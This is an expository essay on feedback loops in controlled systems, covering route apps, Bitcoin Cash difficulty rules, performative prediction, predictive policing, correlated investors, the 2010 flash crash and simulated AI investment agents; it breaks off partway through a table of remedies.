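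This concern long predates smartphones. Ben-Akiva, de Palma and Kaysi (1991), in *Dynamic network models and driver information systems*, argued that studying the new systems for informing drivers required models of how congestion changes over time. They built on earlier work that covered how drivers choose routes and departure times and adjust both from day to day. A model with fixed routes would leave out drivers' responses to the information, which create the feedback.

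One remedy is to give drivers a predicted travel time instead of the current one. *Realizing Wardrop Equilbria with Real-Time Traffic Information* (2009) simulated a stalled vehicle on a main road with a slower bypass. When drivers relied on current travel times, the main road's travel time oscillated strongly, with a period related to how long the congestion took to clear. Predicted times, based on the number of vehicles already on the road when a driver set out, gave better results. But keeping the main road out of heavy congestion meant sending some drivers onto the bypass even when it was slower for them, which they could reasonably resent.

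Another remedy is to inform fewer people. *Obscuring digital route choice information prevents delay-induced congestion* (2021) models drivers who overreact to out-of-date travel times and cause congestion. Giving the information to only some of them can prevent this. Bianchin and Pasqualetti found in *Routing Apps May Deteriorate Performance in Traffic Networks* (2020) that widespread use of routing apps can make drivers switch back and forth between highways. They proposed controlling how quickly travellers react.

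Route recommendations can harm traffic without making it oscillate, so a city that checks only for oscillations can miss the problem. Toso, Frasca and Kibangou (2023), in *Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks*, modelled roads of limited capacity on which some drivers follow an app and others have fixed preferences. Traffic in their model always settles, but depending on how many drivers use the app, it can settle into a state where only some drivers get through and the rest queue at the start.

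All of these results come from models and simulations, although Bianchin and Pasqualetti combined theirs with data from highway sensors. The results make it plausible that navigation apps destabilise some roads some of the time, but we can't tell from them how often this happens or whether the apps still save time overall.

### Bitcoin Cash and the miners who timed its rule

Cryptocurrencies offer better records of people responding to a control rule, because the rule is public and every adjustment is recorded. Bitcoin groups payments into blocks. People called miners run computers that compete to add the next block by trying numbers until one solves a puzzle, and the winning miner earns new coins. The set point is an average of one block every ten minutes. The software can't measure the total computing power directly, so it estimates it from how fast blocks arrive and adjusts the puzzle's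 difficulty to match.

Bitcoin's software adjusts the difficulty of its mining puzzle every 2,016 blocks, or about every two weeks. If those blocks took one week, the difficulty doubles, and no single change can exceed a factor of four. Noda, Okumura and Hashimoto (2020) point out in *An Economic Analysis of Difficulty Adjustment Algorithms in Proof-of-Work Blockchain Systems* that this rule ignores the miners' response. An easier puzzle pays better per attempt, so miners switch on more machines, and blocks then arrive faster than intended. If a 1 percent better chance of winning attracts e percent more computing power, the rule multiplies each deviation by −e. This is the same equation as in the electricity market, and the swings grow if e is above 1. Noda and colleagues expect the response to be strong when the reward barely covers miners' electricity bills, because a small change then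 determines whether many machines run.

On 1 August 2017, Bitcoin split in two after a dispute over how many payments a block should hold. The same machines could mine either currency, but the new one, Bitcoin Cash, was worth much less, so it risked attracting too few miners. With only a tenth of the expected computing power, its first 2,016 blocks would take twenty weeks, and the mining difficulty could not fall until they were complete.

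The developers therefore added an emergency rule, which Bitcoin Cash Node's *UAHF Technical Specification* (2017) describes. The software compares the time of the latest block with that of the block six places earlier, using the median of eleven timestamps for each. The gap should be about an hour. If it is 12 hours or more, the difficulty of the next block falls by 20 percent. The stated reason was that computing power depends on the market price and is hard to predict. There was no matching emergency increase, so difficulty could fall several times in a day but could rise only after 2,016 blocks.

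Song (2017) reported on the news site CoinDesk that the rule triggered two emergency cuts in the first weekend, after which Bitcoin Cash was 16.7 percent as difficult to mine as Bitcoin. Miners then learned to time their entry, which Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2019) call "fickle mining" in *Bitcoin vs. Bitcoin Cash*. A fickle miner works on Bitcoin while watching both difficulties, moves to Bitcoin Cash when its difficulty drops, and leaves when it rises. Difficulty is easier to predict than a coin's price, and miners at two large mining pools, where they combine their computing power, could change coins with a single click.

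Kwon and colleagues recorded the two pools from 29 September to 6 October 2017. Each time miners moved to Bitcoin Cash, it produced 2,016 blocks within three days instead of fourteen. Under the regular rule, the difficulty then rises by the maximum factor of four, and those miners leave. Six consecutive emergency cuts of 20% bring the difficulty back to about 1.05 times its earlier level (4 × 0.8⁶), and the cycle can start again.

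Some miners still had to mine the few slow Bitcoin Cash blocks that triggered the difficulty cuts, even though Bitcoin paid better at the time. Bitcoin Magazine's *Miners Are Milking Bcash’s Difficulty Adjustments (and Why This Is a Problem)* suggested that some were either accepting a short-term loss or coordinating with others. On some days blocks arrived about every minute, and on others there were almost none for at least 12 hours. New coins were entering circulation at about four times the intended rate, at the expense of people who already held them. Bitcoin's users also waited longer whenever its miners left. Kwon and colleagues found that at one point only five miners remained on Bitcoin Cash, and two of them had about 70 percent of the mining power, although the system was designed not to depend on any small group.

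The software worked as specified. The developers had treated computing power as an outside disturbance, like the weather, but much of it belonged to people who could read the rule and profit from it.

### Two attempts to repair the rule

Bitcoin Cash replaced the emergency rule on 13 November 2017. Under the new rule, the software resets the difficulty at every block, using the work done and the time taken over roughly the last 144 blocks, or one day (Bitcoin Cash Node, *November 13th Bitcoin Cash Hardfork Technical Details*, 2017). Difficulty could now rise as easily as it fell. The multi-day cycle ended, and Kwon and colleagues found the two currencies close to stable coexistence, although some miners were still switching in December.

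Bitcoin and Bitcoin Cash shared miners, so their control loops were coupled, and the faster loop could disturb the slower one. *The Bitcoin Cash Difficulty Adjustment Mechanism* (2017), published by the research arm of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, gives a simplified example in which the price of Bitcoin Cash doubles from 0.2 to 0.4 bitcoin. At first all the computing power moves to Bitcoin Cash, and its blocks arrive every 1.7 minutes. Within a day its difficulty catches up, and its blocks again arrive every ten minutes. Bitcoin is left with two-thirds of the total computing power instead of five-sixths, so its blocks take 12.5 minutes until its own difficulty adjusts, which can take around two weeks.

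The new rule also had a fault. Noda and colleagues proved that it was stable in their model, even when miners respond very strongly. But *Unstable Throughput* (Ilie, Werner and colleagues, 2020) found a daily cycle in the blocks that Bitcoin Cash had actually produced. Blocks came every ten minutes on average, as intended, yet some hours had many blocks and others none. The proof concerned a single currency whose miners switch their machines on and off, whereas real miners could move between two currencies. Bitcoin Cash had only about 3 percent as much computing power as Bitcoin, so a small part of Bitcoin's miners could overwhelm it.

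Ilie and colleagues traced the cycle to the one-day average. When miners arrive and produce a burst of fast blocks, the difficulty rises and they leave. A day later, those fast blocks drop out of the average, so the average block time goes up even though computing power has not changed since the miners left. A longer block time normally means that computing power has fallen, so the software makes the puzzle easier, which attracts the miners back. A moving average can damp brief noise, as it does for Minnesota's toll, but this one also made each disturbance recur a day later.

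In November 2020 Bitcoin Cash changed the rule again. *2020-NOV-15 ASERT Difficulty Adjustment Algorithm (aserti3-2d)* (freetrader, Toomim and colleagues, 2020) sets out the new formula, which compares the chain with a timetable of one block every ten minutes from a fixed starting point. The difficulty doubles for every two days the chain runs ahead of the timetable and halves for every two days it runs behind. This is a form of integral action, because the gap between the chain and its timetable is the sum of all past errors. The formula uses only this total, so no old block can disturb it by dropping out. This time the developers treated the miners as part of the system, describing the algorithm as one component of a feedback loop that regulates computing power.

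The case for the new formula rested on simulations. Ilie and colleagues tested a nearly identical one over 100,000 simulated blocks, with two groups of switching miners that each had four times as much mining power as the loyal ones. The daily cycle appeared under the 2017 rule but not under the new formula. The average block time was 604 seconds with the old rule and 600 with the new one, so someone checking only the average would hardly have noticed the difference.

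## Predictions that change what they predict

A forecast can change what people do even if its only purpose is to describe the future. If a bank's software predicts that a loan applicant is likely to default, the bank may charge her a higher interest rate, which raises her payments and makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) uses this example to introduce performative predictions, whose use changes the outcomes they are meant to predict.

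Economists worried about this long before machine learning. According to the survey *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that reliable economic forecasts were impossible because publishing one changes the economy. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a published forecast can still come true. Simon considered an election in which the forecast sways voters. Suppose a candidate would get 30 percent of the vote if the forecast gave her 0 percent, and 70 percent if it gave her 100 percent. The result is above the forecast at one end and below it at the other, so if the vote changes smoothly with the forecast, the two must be equal somewhere in between. (If the relation is a straight line, they are equal at 50 percent.) The argument proves that such a forecast exists but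 gives no practical way to find it. The same problem underlies the Lucas critique, which warns that past patterns may break down once a government bases policy on them.

### The retraining loop

Organisations that use predictive software usually deal with changing data by retraining, which creates a feedback loop:

1. Developers fit a model to past data, choosing the version with the smallest error.
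2. The organisation deploys it and acts on its predictions.
3. People respond, so the new data differ from the old.
4. Developers fit the next model to the new data, and the organisation deploys that one.

A model with a single number is enough to see what can happen. Suppose a seaside town publishes a weekly forecast of how many more visitors than usual its beach will get, in hundreds. In good weather, 100 extra people come if the forecast is 0. Each further 100 in the forecast changes the turnout by ε hundred. If the software simply uses last week's turnout as its new forecast, then

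next forecast = 1 + ε × present forecast

| Week | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = −0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.69 | settles at 0.67 |
| ε = −1.2 | 0 | 1 | −0.2 | 1.24 | −0.49 | 1.59 | growing swings |
| ε = 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.88 | 1.94 | settles at 2 |
| ε = 1.2 | 0 | 1 | 2.2 | 3.64 | 5.37 | 7.44 | runaway |

If ε is negative, the forecast is self-defeating. People who dislike crowds stay away when the forecast is high, so successive forecasts are alternately too high and too low. If ε is positive, the forecast is self-fulfilling, perhaps because people take a high number to mean the beach is worth visiting. Each forecast then moves the next one in the same direction. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give traffic predictions as an example of self-defeating forecasts and video recommendations as an example of self-fulfilling ones, since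 people are more likely to watch what a platform displays prominently.

The forecast would equal the turnout at 1/(1 − ε), and its distance from that value is multiplied by ε each week. The forecast therefore swings around that value if ε is negative and drifts in one direction if ε is positive, and the movement dies out only if ε is between −1 and 1. At −1.2, the swings grow by a fifth every week, as they did in the unstable electricity market. At 1.2, forecast and turnout would agree only at 500 visitors fewer than usual, and the forecast moves steadily away from that figure until the beach is full.

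### When retraining settles

Real models have many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and make a different prediction for each person. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if retraining it on the data that its own use produces gives the same model back. They proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if

sensitivity < strong convexity ÷ smoothness

- Sensitivity is the most that the data can shift when the parameters change by one unit. Perdomo and colleagues measure the shift by the "earth mover's distance", which treats two sets of data as heaps of soil and asks how much soil one would have to move, and how far, to turn one heap into the other.
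- Strong convexity is how sharply the error curves upwards around the best model for a fixed set of data. Sharp curvature holds the best model in place.
- Smoothness, despite its name, is a limit on how fast the slope of the error can change when the data or the parameters change. If this number is large, a small change in the data can move the best model a long way.

In the beach example, if the error is the squared difference between forecast and turnout, the strong convexity and smoothness constants both equal 2. Their ratio is 1, which matches the table.

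The theorem also shows that each retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most sensitivity × smoothness ÷ strong convexity. If that factor is 0.5, seven rounds remove 99 percent of the distance, but at 0.9 it can take 44 rounds, which could mean almost four years for a bank that retrains its model every month. At a factor of 1 or more, retraining can fail to settle. It can also fail with a very small sensitivity if the error is not strongly convex, because the best model can then jump between extremes.

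### A threshold that never settles

The theorem assumes that a small change in the model causes only a small change in the data. This is false when an organisation acts differently on either side of a cutoff. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites evidence from public schools in Wisconsin, where students get extra help if their predicted probability of graduating is below a cutoff, and their actual chance of graduating jumps at that cutoff.

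Perdomo and colleagues give an extreme example in which the prediction is a number between 0 and 1. The outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least a half, and 1 if it is lower. Suppose a school predicts the share of a class that will graduate, and hires tutors only if the prediction is below a half. With tutors everyone graduates, and without them nobody does. If the school predicts 1, it hires no tutors and nobody graduates. After retraining on that result it predicts 0, so it hires tutors and everyone graduates. The next prediction is 1 again, and the cycle repeats. No stable model exists, because retraining always changes the prediction. Simon's argument doesn't apply because it holds only when the outcome changes smoothly with the prediction, and here the outcome jumps at a half.

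Where a stable model does exist, it may still be hard to find. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, proved that finding one is "PPAD-complete" when the factor in the theorem is even slightly above 1. That makes it as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in a game from which no player gains by deviating alone. Such an equilibrium always exists, but nobody knows a fast general method for finding one. The result holds even if the error is simply squared and people's response is linear. The task is easy with one number. For the beach at ε = −1.2, the stable forecast is 1/2.2, or about 0.45. The difficulty comes with many parameters that have to stay within limits. The proof is also about the worst cases, and it doesn't establish whether a typical credit score is one of them.

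### Choosing between models at random

Farina and Perdomo avoid both problems by giving up on a single model. Their method uses regret, which is the total error of the models an algorithm has used minus the total error of the best single model it could have used throughout, chosen with hindsight. In a "no-regret" algorithm, the regret per round shrinks towards zero whatever data arrive. Two common methods are no-regret under fairly mild conditions. One retrains on the whole history instead of only the latest data. The other, gradient descent, adjusts the model a little after each observation.

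They proved that an organisation can reach stability by keeping every model a no-regret algorithm produces and drawing one at random for each prediction. On the data this mixture generates, no single model would have beaten the mixture's average error by more than the regret per round. The proof requires the error to be bounded but assumes nothing about how people respond. It works because no-regret algorithms keep their guarantee even against an opponent who sees each model before choosing the data, and a population responding to a model can do no worse than such an opponent.

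The drawback is that the organisation has to deploy many models to learn how people respond to them. Farina and Perdomo (2026) point out in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* that a large platform might collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but release a new model only a few dozen times a year. Their follow-up method needs far fewer deployments when high accuracy is required. Making the margin ten times smaller multiplies the number of deployments under the old method but only adds to it under the new one. The number still grows with the model's parameter count, so the method looks more practical for a simple credit score than for a model with millions of parameters.

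Farina and Perdomo show that averaging the parameters of a mixture from the new method gives a single stable model if the factor in the original theorem is at most 1. At ε = −1, for example, the beach forecast alternates between 0 and 1, and the average, 0.5, is the stable forecast. But Farina and Perdomo call the conditions behind that theorem "patently false in practice", so most organisations would have to keep the mixture.

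### Stable predictions can be bad ones

Predictions can stabilize while the treatment people receive keeps changing. Suppose the school starts with a prediction of 1 and then retrains on the average of all past years. Its predictions run 1, 0, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5, 0.43 and soon settle close to 0.5. Yet every second prediction falls just below the cutoff, so one class gets tutors and graduates while the next gets none and fails. If the school instead draws one of these models at random for each student, about half of every class gets a tutor, and two students with identical records may be treated differently by chance. A later section explains how such unequal treatment can also arise without deliberate randomness.

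Stability also doesn't guarantee good results. The school would do best by always predicting 0, because it would then always hire tutors and everyone would graduate. But those predictions would always be wrong, so retraining would change them.

A stable model may be less accurate than the alternatives. Suppose an event is certain to happen if the forecast gives it a 100 percent chance, certain not to happen at 0 percent, and a coin toss at 50 percent. All three forecasts are stable and calibrated, meaning that events happen as often as predicted, but the 50 percent forecast gives no indication of whether the event will happen in any particular case. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that predictions can pass every such test of calibration while explaining none of the variation in outcomes. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and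 Zrnic, 2021) describes a case in which retraining reliably converges to the model with the largest error, when each model is judged on the data it would produce. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data a stable model generates never contradict it.

In medicine, this can hide harm to patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer. The hospital trains a model to predict survival from how fast a tumour grows, and treats only the patients predicted to live longest. Fast-growing tumours shorten life but respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds treatment from the patients who would have benefited. They die sooner, as predicted, and the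 model becomes better at telling the two groups apart.

The example is hypothetical, but doctors do treat some lung cancer patients less aggressively when a score predicts a poor outcome. A model that helps patients can also look less accurate, because the patients it marks as high-risk do better than predicted if doctors give them an effective treatment. A hospital that monitored only accuracy might withdraw a model that was saving lives. Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore argue that such a model should be judged by whether patients do better once doctors start using it, rather than by its accuracy.

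### Predictive policing

Some police forces use software to predict where crime will happen and send patrols there. The crimes those patrols find go into the records that the software learns from. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), Ensign, Friedler and colleagues analyse this loop mathematically. The loop can run away even if crime itself doesn't change, because the predictions affect where the police look and so what they record.

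In their model, one officer covers two areas, A and B. An urn holds red balls for A and black balls for B, in proportion to the crimes on record. Each day:

1. The officer draws a ball at random, goes to the matching area and puts the ball back.
2. She discovers a crime with a probability equal to the area's true crime rate.
3. If she does, she adds another ball of the same colour.

If the two areas have the same crime rate, the urn does not reliably settle on an even split of patrols. If it starts with one ball of each colour, A's long-run share is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 percent, depending on chance in the early draws. If the rates are 10 percent in A and 11 percent in B, all the patrols eventually go to B, whereas a split proportional to the crime rates would send B about 52 percent of them.

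This runaway can take a very long time, however. Ignoring chance, the number of red balls grows in proportion to the number of black balls raised to the power 10/11. If the urn starts with 100 of each, B needs nearly 8,000 years of daily visits to reach two-thirds of the patrols. The runaway is much faster if the gap in crime rates is larger or the software forgets old records. Ensign and colleagues simulated two areas of Oakland, California, using estimates of 3.69 and 2.82 drug crimes a day. To imitate the limited memory of PredPol, a widely used commercial program, they gave each ball a 1 percent chance of disappearing each day. Over 1,000 simulated days, the patrols converged on the first area alone, although it had only 56.7 percent of the crime.

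Police also learn about crime from residents' calls, which do not depend on where the patrols go. Including these calls weakens the feedback without removing it. If calls and discoveries have equal weight, the formula in the paper gives the first area a long-run share of about 60 percent instead of 56.7, which is a small lasting error rather than a runaway. This result depends on residents everywhere reporting crime at its true rate.

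Ensign and colleagues propose filtering the records before they reach the software. If 90 percent of patrols go to A, the police discard 90 percent of the incidents that patrols discover there, and only 10 percent of those they discover in B. The chance that a visit adds a record is then 0.9 × 0.1 × A's crime rate for A, and 0.1 × 0.9 × B's crime rate for B. The factor of 0.09 is the same for both, so the records grow in proportion to crime. The correction doesn't require access to the software's inner workings. When the researchers simulated PredPol for a year, its predictions varied wildly from run to run without the filter. With the filter, the predictions stayed around the correct ratio but were still very noisy.

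It is less clear how far this describes real police forces. *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019) treats the runaway as established, and cites work by Kristian Lum and William Isaac as showing that PredPol reinforces existing inequities. Ensign and colleagues also call the effect empirically shown, based on the same work. But Lum and Isaac simulated what PredPol would do in Oakland, using historical police records and an artificial population of drug users. Their results are good evidence that the algorithm can run away under those conditions, but they did not measure what happened in a city that used it.

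Ensign and colleagues acknowledge several simplifications. Their urn model uses only incident counts, while a real program might use other data. It also treats all crimes alike, although patrols discover some types far more easily than others. They assume that recorded crime follows true crime, despite considerable evidence that reporting varies by area and type of crime. Without that assumption, they expect the runaway feedback to remain, but their correction may no longer work.

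The urn model also leaves out deterrence, which could reverse the feedback. Patrols may add to an area's recorded crime by discovering offences, but they may also reduce it by preventing them. If prevention is the stronger effect, predictions of crime are self-defeating, and patrols might move back and forth between areas instead of staying in one. Which effect is stronger probably differs between drug possession, which police mostly find by looking, and burglary, which victims report. A police force could test this by sending a small share of its patrols to randomly chosen areas and comparing the crimes they record with the software's predictions.

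### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the principle that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a family who learn that a model predicts students' success partly from the number of books at home, and who buy more books to help their child's application to university. The number is informative while it reflects a family's interest in learning, but becomes less so once families buy books to raise it.

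This is performative prediction, because the model changed the data. But as Kehrenberg and colleagues stress, many performative predictions don't involve anyone trying to influence a measure. Drivers who crowd onto a road because an app showed it as the fastest only want to get home. The cancer patients in the radiotherapy example did nothing to change their scores. The predictions in that example also became more accurate, whereas Goodhart's law describes a measure that gets worse.

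The policing loop is closer to Goodhart's law because recorded crime does become a poor measure of actual crime, but the cause is different. In the urn model, the officer honestly records what she finds, and the records become distorted because she is sent to some places more than others. Goodhart's law would apply if her commander rewarded officers for the number of incidents they recorded, and they began to log trivial offences to raise their totals. Discarding some of the records from heavily patrolled areas can correct for where the police looked, but it wouldn't stop officers from padding their figures.

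## Synchronisation: many systems making the same move

A large population can steady a control loop, because one person's decision hardly changes the total. Some drivers enter an express lane early and some late, so the coils in the road record a fairly even flow. This steadying effect disappears when people move together. Synchronisation makes disturbances larger and can also raise a loop's gain, as when every user of a route app takes the same road.

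### A thousand investors can count as five

Suppose 1,000 investors each estimate what a company's shares are worth, and each is typically wrong by $10. If their errors are independent, the high guesses mostly cancel the low ones, and the average is typically wrong by about 32 cents. If instead they read some of the same news, so that any two investors' errors have a correlation of 0.2 (0 means unrelated and 1 means identical), the average is typically wrong by $4.48.

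For n actors with a correlation of ρ between every pair, the rule is

(error of the average ÷ error of one actor)² = ρ + (1 − ρ)/n

Here "error" means the standard deviation, assuming the actors have no shared bias on average. The table gives the error of the average as a share of one actor's error. Adding actors shrinks only the last term, so this share cannot fall below the square root of ρ.

| Correlation | 10 actors | 100 actors | 1,000 actors | 1,000,000 actors |
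|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32% | 10% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 33% | 14% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 53% | 46% | 45% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 74% | 71% | 71% | 71% |

A correlation of 0.2 between investors' errors is easy to miss. One investor's error would explain only 4 percent of the variation in another's, so someone comparing two investors would probably conclude that they decide independently.

The same arithmetic applies to actions. If 1,000 accounts each buy or sell $1,000 of shares at random, their purchases and sales nearly cancel, and the net trade is typically about $32,000. If the correlation between any two accounts' trades is 0.2, the net trade is typically about $448,000, which the rest of the market has to absorb.

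This can also be expressed as the effective number of independent actors, n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of actors and ρ is the correlation between them. With a correlation of 0.2, this number is about 5 for either 1,000 or a million actors.

### The same model, the same data or the same rule

Actors can end up making the same move for different reasons, and a remedy for one may do nothing about another.

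- The same model: two banks buy credit-scoring software from one supplier. Their customers are different, but both banks misjudge the same kind of applicant.
- The same data: two funds use models from rival companies, and both models read the same false news report.
- The same rule or incentive: two households have different car chargers from different makers, and both chargers start at midnight because electricity gets cheaper then.

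A bank can avoid sharing another bank's mistakes by changing its supplier. A household that changes its charger will still start charging at midnight, because the incentive to start then remains. The Bitcoin Cash miners also responded to a shared incentive, as the same coin paid best for all of them.

Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, estimates how far shared models reduce the variety of investment advice. He starts from the market shares of AI chatbots in September 2026, when one provider had 80.5 percent of worldwide use. With those shares, two users picked at random have a 66 percent chance of using the same provider. He then takes from another study an estimate that 48 percent of the variation in a model's views is common to all models, and he assumes that 40 percent of the variation in advice comes from the client's own circumstances. The correlation between two clients'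 advice is then

0.6 × (0.48 + 0.52 × 0.66) = 0.49

This makes any number of clients equivalent to about two independent investors. If every client used a different provider, the 0.66 would become zero, but the equivalent number of independent investors would rise only to 3.5, because the models' outputs would still be correlated.

These numbers are rough because the market shares cover every use of chatbots and the 40 percent is a guess. If 90 percent of the variation came from the client, the highest value Kohli tried, the effective number would be about 12, which is still very small for a service with millions of clients.

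### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell sharply within minutes and recovered most of the loss within half an hour. The country's two market regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, reconstructed the events in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). Much of the activity was in the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large companies.

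- 2:32 p.m.: In an already nervous market, a mutual fund group began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it owned against a fall. Its software aimed to sell 9 percent of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price and however quickly that completed the sale.
- 2:32 to 2:45: The software sold about 35,000 contracts. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within seconds or less, were among the first buyers. Other firms bought E-minis and sold the underlying shares, which spread the fall to the stock market.
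- 2:45:28: Offers to buy had shrunk to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 percent of the level at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds.
- 2:45:33: Trading resumed, prices steadied and the E-mini soon began to recover.
- 2:40 to 3:00: In more than 300 individual securities, over 20,000 trades took place at prices 60 percent or more away from those at 2:40. Many came from small investors' stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once a price falls to a chosen level.
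- 3:08: The E-mini was back almost to where it had been before the drop.

Preliminary figures from the SEC (2010) show the S&P 500 down 4.35 percent at 2:40 and 8.58 percent at its low a few minutes later. The fund's software kept selling until 2:51, when the market was already rising, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

The software's rule created a feedback loop because it measured trading volume, and its own sales added to that volume. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* describes fast traders buying contracts and then reselling them, which led the software to sell more. Suppose, for illustration, that each contract from the fund led to six trades within a minute, counting the first sale. Each contract sold would then add 0.09 × 6, or 0.54, to the next minute's sales, and the software would eventually sell about 2.2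 times as fast as it would have without the loop. With just over eleven trades per contract, this gain would reach 1, and sales would keep growing for as long as the resales kept pace. Volume was a poor thing to measure because, although high volume normally means that a market can absorb a large sale, much of it here was the same contracts changing hands.

*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) uses confidential records of every E-mini trade on that day and the three days before. It examines go-betweens, firms that buy from one trader and soon sell to another. Together, these firms never held more than about 6,000 contracts, while the fund wanted to sell 75,000. The most active go-betweens, which the paper classifies as high-frequency traders, did not change their trading pattern when prices collapsed, but the slower ones did. A 2014 draft by Kirilenko and colleagues concluded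 that high-frequency traders had not caused the crash but had contributed to it by trading ahead of slower participants.

The fast traders all kept their holdings small, as they always had, rather than panicking or leaving the market. As a result, the market could absorb little of what the fund was selling, even though a great many trades were taking place.

The crash is only partly a case of synchronisation, because one seller started it. The clearest example of many people making the same move came afterwards, when stop-loss orders that people had placed independently all triggered within a few minutes. Each order was a sensible precaution for the person who placed it. The five-second pause in the E-mini helped because it gave buyers time to return, but pauses also have drawbacks, which a later section covers.

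### Thirty AI investors and one fund

The software of 2010 followed rules written by people. Newer systems can learn a rule or work out each decision afresh, so it isn't obvious that they would move together in the same way. *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, tested this in a simulation of investors deciding whether to pull their money out of a fund.

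The fund has 50 investors, of whom 30 are free to leave. Anyone who leaves gets back 1. To pay out 1, the fund has to sell investments worth 1.25, because hurried sales fetch a bad price, and those who stay bear the loss. Their payout also depends on the strength of the fund's investments, a number between 0 and 1. At a strength of 0.6, an investor who could leave but stays gets 1.20 if nobody leaves, but only 0.79 if the other 29 who are free to leave do so. Staying and leaving pay the same if exactly 20 others leave.

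At strengths from 0.5 to a little over 0.75, each investor should therefore do what the rest do, as in a bank run. Below that range everyone should leave, and above it everyone should stay.

Anand and colleagues gave these decisions to two kinds of AI. The first, Q-learning, is a simple form of trial and error. Each agent keeps a score for leaving and a score for staying, usually picks the option with the higher score, and then moves that option's score 10 percent of the way towards what the agent has just earned. The agents practised for 500,000 rounds, experimenting less and less. The second was DeepSeek's R1, a language model that read a description of the fund and reasoned its way to a decision. Each of the 30 investors was a separate copy that had no contact with the others.

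| Condition | Q-learning agents | Language-model agents |
|---|---|---|
| Strength known, no risk of default | All leave below about 0.56, all stay above it | Split across much of the middle range |
| Fund may default, same average return | Mass departures up to about 0.85 | Almost no change |
| Each sees a slightly different estimate of strength | Some leave and some stay, with too many leaving if the estimates are imprecise | A shared cutoff, close to what theory predicts |

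The Q-learning agents moved together in the first two conditions, which made them worse off when there was a risk of default. At a strength of 0.8, for example, the fund pays 2 four times out of five and nothing otherwise, so staying earns 1.6 on average if everyone stays. But each default cuts an agent's score for staying by 10 percent. Five defaults in a row would take it from 1.6 to 0.94, below the guaranteed 1 from leaving. The chance of such a run is only about 1 in 3,000, but over enough rounds it becomes likely. After that, the agent stays only when it happens to experiment, which it does less and less often, so the score seldom recovers. Each agent that leaves also lowers what the others earn by staying.

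At that strength, most of the simulated groups first learned to stay and later drifted back to leaving. Agents that adjusted their scores in larger steps drifted back sooner, while the slowest learners hardly left during the simulation. The learning rate acts as a gain, as it did in the training of neural networks.

The agents settled on the same choice because they learned in the same way, even though they did not share a model or copy each other. Anand and colleagues point out that this choice earned the agents less, whereas Q-learning programs in earlier simulations settled on outcomes that raised their own profits, such as high prices.

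The language models' result was more surprising, because identical copies with identical instructions disagreed. Some expected the others to stay, some thought both choices were equally likely, and some wanted to avoid the worst case. The researchers had set the randomness in the model's answers to the minimum, and they attributed the differences to tiny numerical variations in the computation. Systems that share a model and its data therefore don't always make the same move, at least when the problem has more than one reasonable answer.

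But the copies were not independent either. When Anand and colleagues removed all mention of money and funds from the instructions, fewer agents chose to leave, although the payoffs were the same. Changing the wording can shift a whole population in one direction without making it unanimous, and by the arithmetic above, even a modest common shift matters in a large population.

These results all come from simulations. The language-model agents each made a single decision and could not reconsider after seeing others leave, so their part of the experiment contains no feedback. The simulations also had no market price, and the only language model tested dates from 2025.

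### Automated advisers in a simulated market

Kohli's model, also a simulation, does have a market price. In it, automated advisers manage the savings of many clients. Each adviser predicts which of 20 large American companies will do well, and updates the client's portfolio when the client opens a conversation, which happens more often after a big price move. The adviser also checks risk daily. In half of the accounts, it cuts shareholdings when the market becomes more volatile, and in 30 percent it halves them when the client has lost more than 15 percent. Heavy selling pushes prices down, which adds to volatility and losses and can trigger more selling. Prices would otherwise follow real share returns from 1990 to 2022, which Kohli reshuffled in blocks.

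His main measure is the size of an extreme fall, counting only the part that the advisers cause. It is the five-day drop that is exceeded one percent of the time. With 1 percent of the market in the advisers' hands, it was 0.62 percent. With 5 percent it was 1.41 percent, and with 15 percent it was 2.16 percent. These drops were also 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as those from an older kind of automated adviser with the same views, which checked each account once a month on staggered dates. (The margins of error are wide. At a 5 percent market share, the ratio could be anything from about 1 to 2.6.)

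The difference barely showed in ordinary volatility. Over ten simulated years, the market's yearly volatility was 19.5 percent without the advisers and 19.7 percent when they managed 15 percent of the market.

Kohli then tried several remedies, running each against the same simulated clients and the same sequence of underlying share returns.

| Remedy | Change in extreme falls |
|---|---|
| Ten equally popular AI providers | 0% (±5) |
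| Much more personal advice | +6% (±3) |
| Strong random noise added to each adviser's views | +12% (±4) |
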